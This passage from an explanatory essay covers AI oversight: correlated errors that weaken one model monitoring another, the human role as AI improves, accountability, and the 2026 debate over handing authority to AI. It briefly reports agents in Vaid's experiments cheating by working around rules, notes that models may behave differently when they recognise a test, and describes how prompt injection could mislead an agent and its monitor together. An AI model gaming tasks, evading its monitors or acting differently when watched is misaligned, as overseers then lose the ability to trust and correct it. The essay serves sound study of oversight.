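*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared mistakes in the multiple-choice answers of several hundred AI models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shashwat Goel and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

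This is a problem for anyone who wants one AI model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company. Using a monitor from a different company may not solve the problem. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

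Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select it.

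Some of this agreement may not reflect shared mistakes. The leaderboard questions came from a test with errors in about 6% of its questions, according to a 2024 estimate. If the official answer is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. This could also help explain why better models seem to share more errors, since a smaller share of their apparent errors are genuine. Answering multiple-choice questions also differs from checking an agent's commands. The studies are good evidence against assuming that AI models err independently, but they don't measure how strongly an agent's errors correlate with its monitor's.

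Designers can reduce the correlation by giving the two checks different information or different methods. Anthropic's monitor does not read the web pages that the agent reads, so a malicious instruction on a page can't directly mislead both. But in the version Anthropic first described, the monitor was also a Claude model, so a misconception common to Claude models could affect both. Fixed payment limits and hardware circuits like those on the Therac-20 don't use a model, so such a misconception can't affect them.

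### When human help stops helping

The only reason Anthropic's study supports for keeping people involved is that they catch errors. Whether they do depends on how good the machine is, so the answer can change, as it has in chess.

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament of this kind using three ordinary computers, against a field that included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs of the time calculated very well but evaluated some long-term plans poorly. The two amateurs were skilled at deciding which positions the computers should analyze and which program's recommendation to follow when the recommendations differed.

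Chess programs kept improving until people had very little left to correct. A human partner, like anyone reviewing a very accurate AI, could then easily add more errors than they removed. People probably remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about each move, but most top games there now end in draws.

We can be confident about when human help has stopped being useful in chess because the rules determine who won, and programs can play millions of games to show which is stronger. It would be harder to tell in a welfare office, where the department and the claimants have no agreed measure of success. The office may keep supervisors long after they have stopped preventing harm, or dismiss them too early.

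### Somebody has to choose

A father playing chess with his six-year-old daughter may want to lose. A program can find the strongest move, and if he explains his aim, it can probably find a convincing way to lose. But it can't determine from the board whether he should let her win.

People are also needed to decide which effects are acceptable and to answer for them afterwards. Anthropic had to make such a choice for its monitor. Given 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones, the quick decision alone would, on average, block 850 of the harmless actions and miss fewer than one of the dangerous ones. With the longer reasoning added, the monitor would block only 40 harmless actions but miss nearly two dangerous ones. Anthropic chose to add the reasoning, which is sensible for a programmer building a prototype, but a hospital might accept more interruptions to miss fewer dangerous actions.

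A more capable monitor could reduce both kinds of error, making the choice matter less. But some choices remain even when the system makes no errors. Suppose a bank has a perfect fraud detector. A customer wants to send his savings to a woman he met online, and he insists on paying her even after the bank correctly tells him she is a swindler. The detector can't help any further, because whether the bank may stop him depends on how much freedom people should have to ruin themselves. Bankers, customers and their children may disagree about that.

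A person or organisation that answers for a decision, and does not just make it, can be asked to explain it, pay compensation, and give up the power to make such decisions again. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) proposes a rule of this kind. When AI systems take high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' bodies or property, he thinks it must be possible to trace those actions to a responsible human or an organisation that humans control. Ball leads an OpenAI team that studies how society could adapt to AI, but was giving his own views.

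On this argument, people have to set the goals and limits, find out what happened, and be able to change the arrangement, but they don't have to approve every action. A clerk who approves 200 commands a day without reading them has no real authority over any of them. The French appeal court held Airbus and Air France responsible as companies for the crash of flight 447, and a company can also be held responsible for a million commands that nobody read.

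Human authority doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The Australian ministers behind Robodebt had all the authority they needed. Authority also depends partly on competence, so the two reasons for keeping people involved are not completely separate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If voters can't understand their options, their right to choose may lose most of its value.

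### Two plans for staying in charge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling how it does them. Their idea of control goes well beyond approving each action and includes audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

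Claude Code is a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Within a few months, people stopped approving individual commands in a product that can delete databases, and many experienced users had done so before the default changed. That is faster than "decades" suggests. But people also wrote the monitor's rules, measured its errors and kept the right to switch it off, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as control. They are optimistic partly because businesses have an incentive to control AI, since poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That incentive would weaken if AI made fewer mistakes without supervision, so it can't by itself keep people in charge of very reliable systems.

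In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement would forbid the cheating in Vaid's experiments, but many of those agents broke a similar rule in their instructions. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well its models would follow the code.

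Microsoft openly acknowledges that the code gives up some useful work to keep people in control. This would make sense even if the model's judgement were better than its user's, because the code depends on people's right to give the orders, not on their ability to catch errors.

### Should people hand over decisions to AI?

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep that right. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think people will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that in many cases they should. People who hold this view compare such systems to self-driving cars. They say it is irrational or even unethical to refuse to use a machine that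 is clearly better at preventing deaths.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Mills notes that Amodei also spoke of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for people to keep control of the future.

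Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of using phrases about human control as slogans while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei.

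Axios stood by its report despite Amodei's denial, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Williams also thinks other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

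Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, and it largely answers the charge that automating a car means surrendering free will. It works less well when a program does both, as Robodebt's did. A program that decides welfare claims completes a task from beginning to end, but it also governs the people who make the claims. Somebody has to decide which tasks also involve governing people, and a company that sells automation has an interest in classifying few tasks that way.

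Others defend a much broader handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. The idea deserves to be taken seriously because people make terrible mistakes about which effects to accept, as well as about facts. If an AI understood better than they did what they would want after careful thought, overruling it would probably make things worse, as it does when a chess player overrules a modern program.

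It is unclear how anyone could confirm that the AI was fully aligned. Tests can't reveal very rare failures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The comparison with cars also leaves out how easily people can change their minds. California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways, and people who let a machine drive can later go back to driving themselves. But Alexander's AI would choose humanity's direction, and that might include whether anyone could ever reverse the decision to put it in charge.

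Teslo objects mainly that such a regime would be undemocratic, because it's hard to see when most of humanity would have agreed to it. A majority vote for a permanent handover would not fully answer this objection, because the majority would be deciding for the minority and for people not yet born, who could not vote to reverse it. A temporary handover with regular votes on renewing it would meet much of the objection, provided that people could still run things without the AI if they voted to end it.

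Many people in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Ball (2026) calls this *The Silent Consensus*, and he said he despised it in the lecture on which he based that essay. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his main evidence, which is that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago and knew how capable AI would be by now would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point against confident forecasts, but it doesn't show that people will keep their influence once AI is cheaper than they are at nearly everything. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

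Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes a handover, but thinks the suggested alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman moved some way towards that position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
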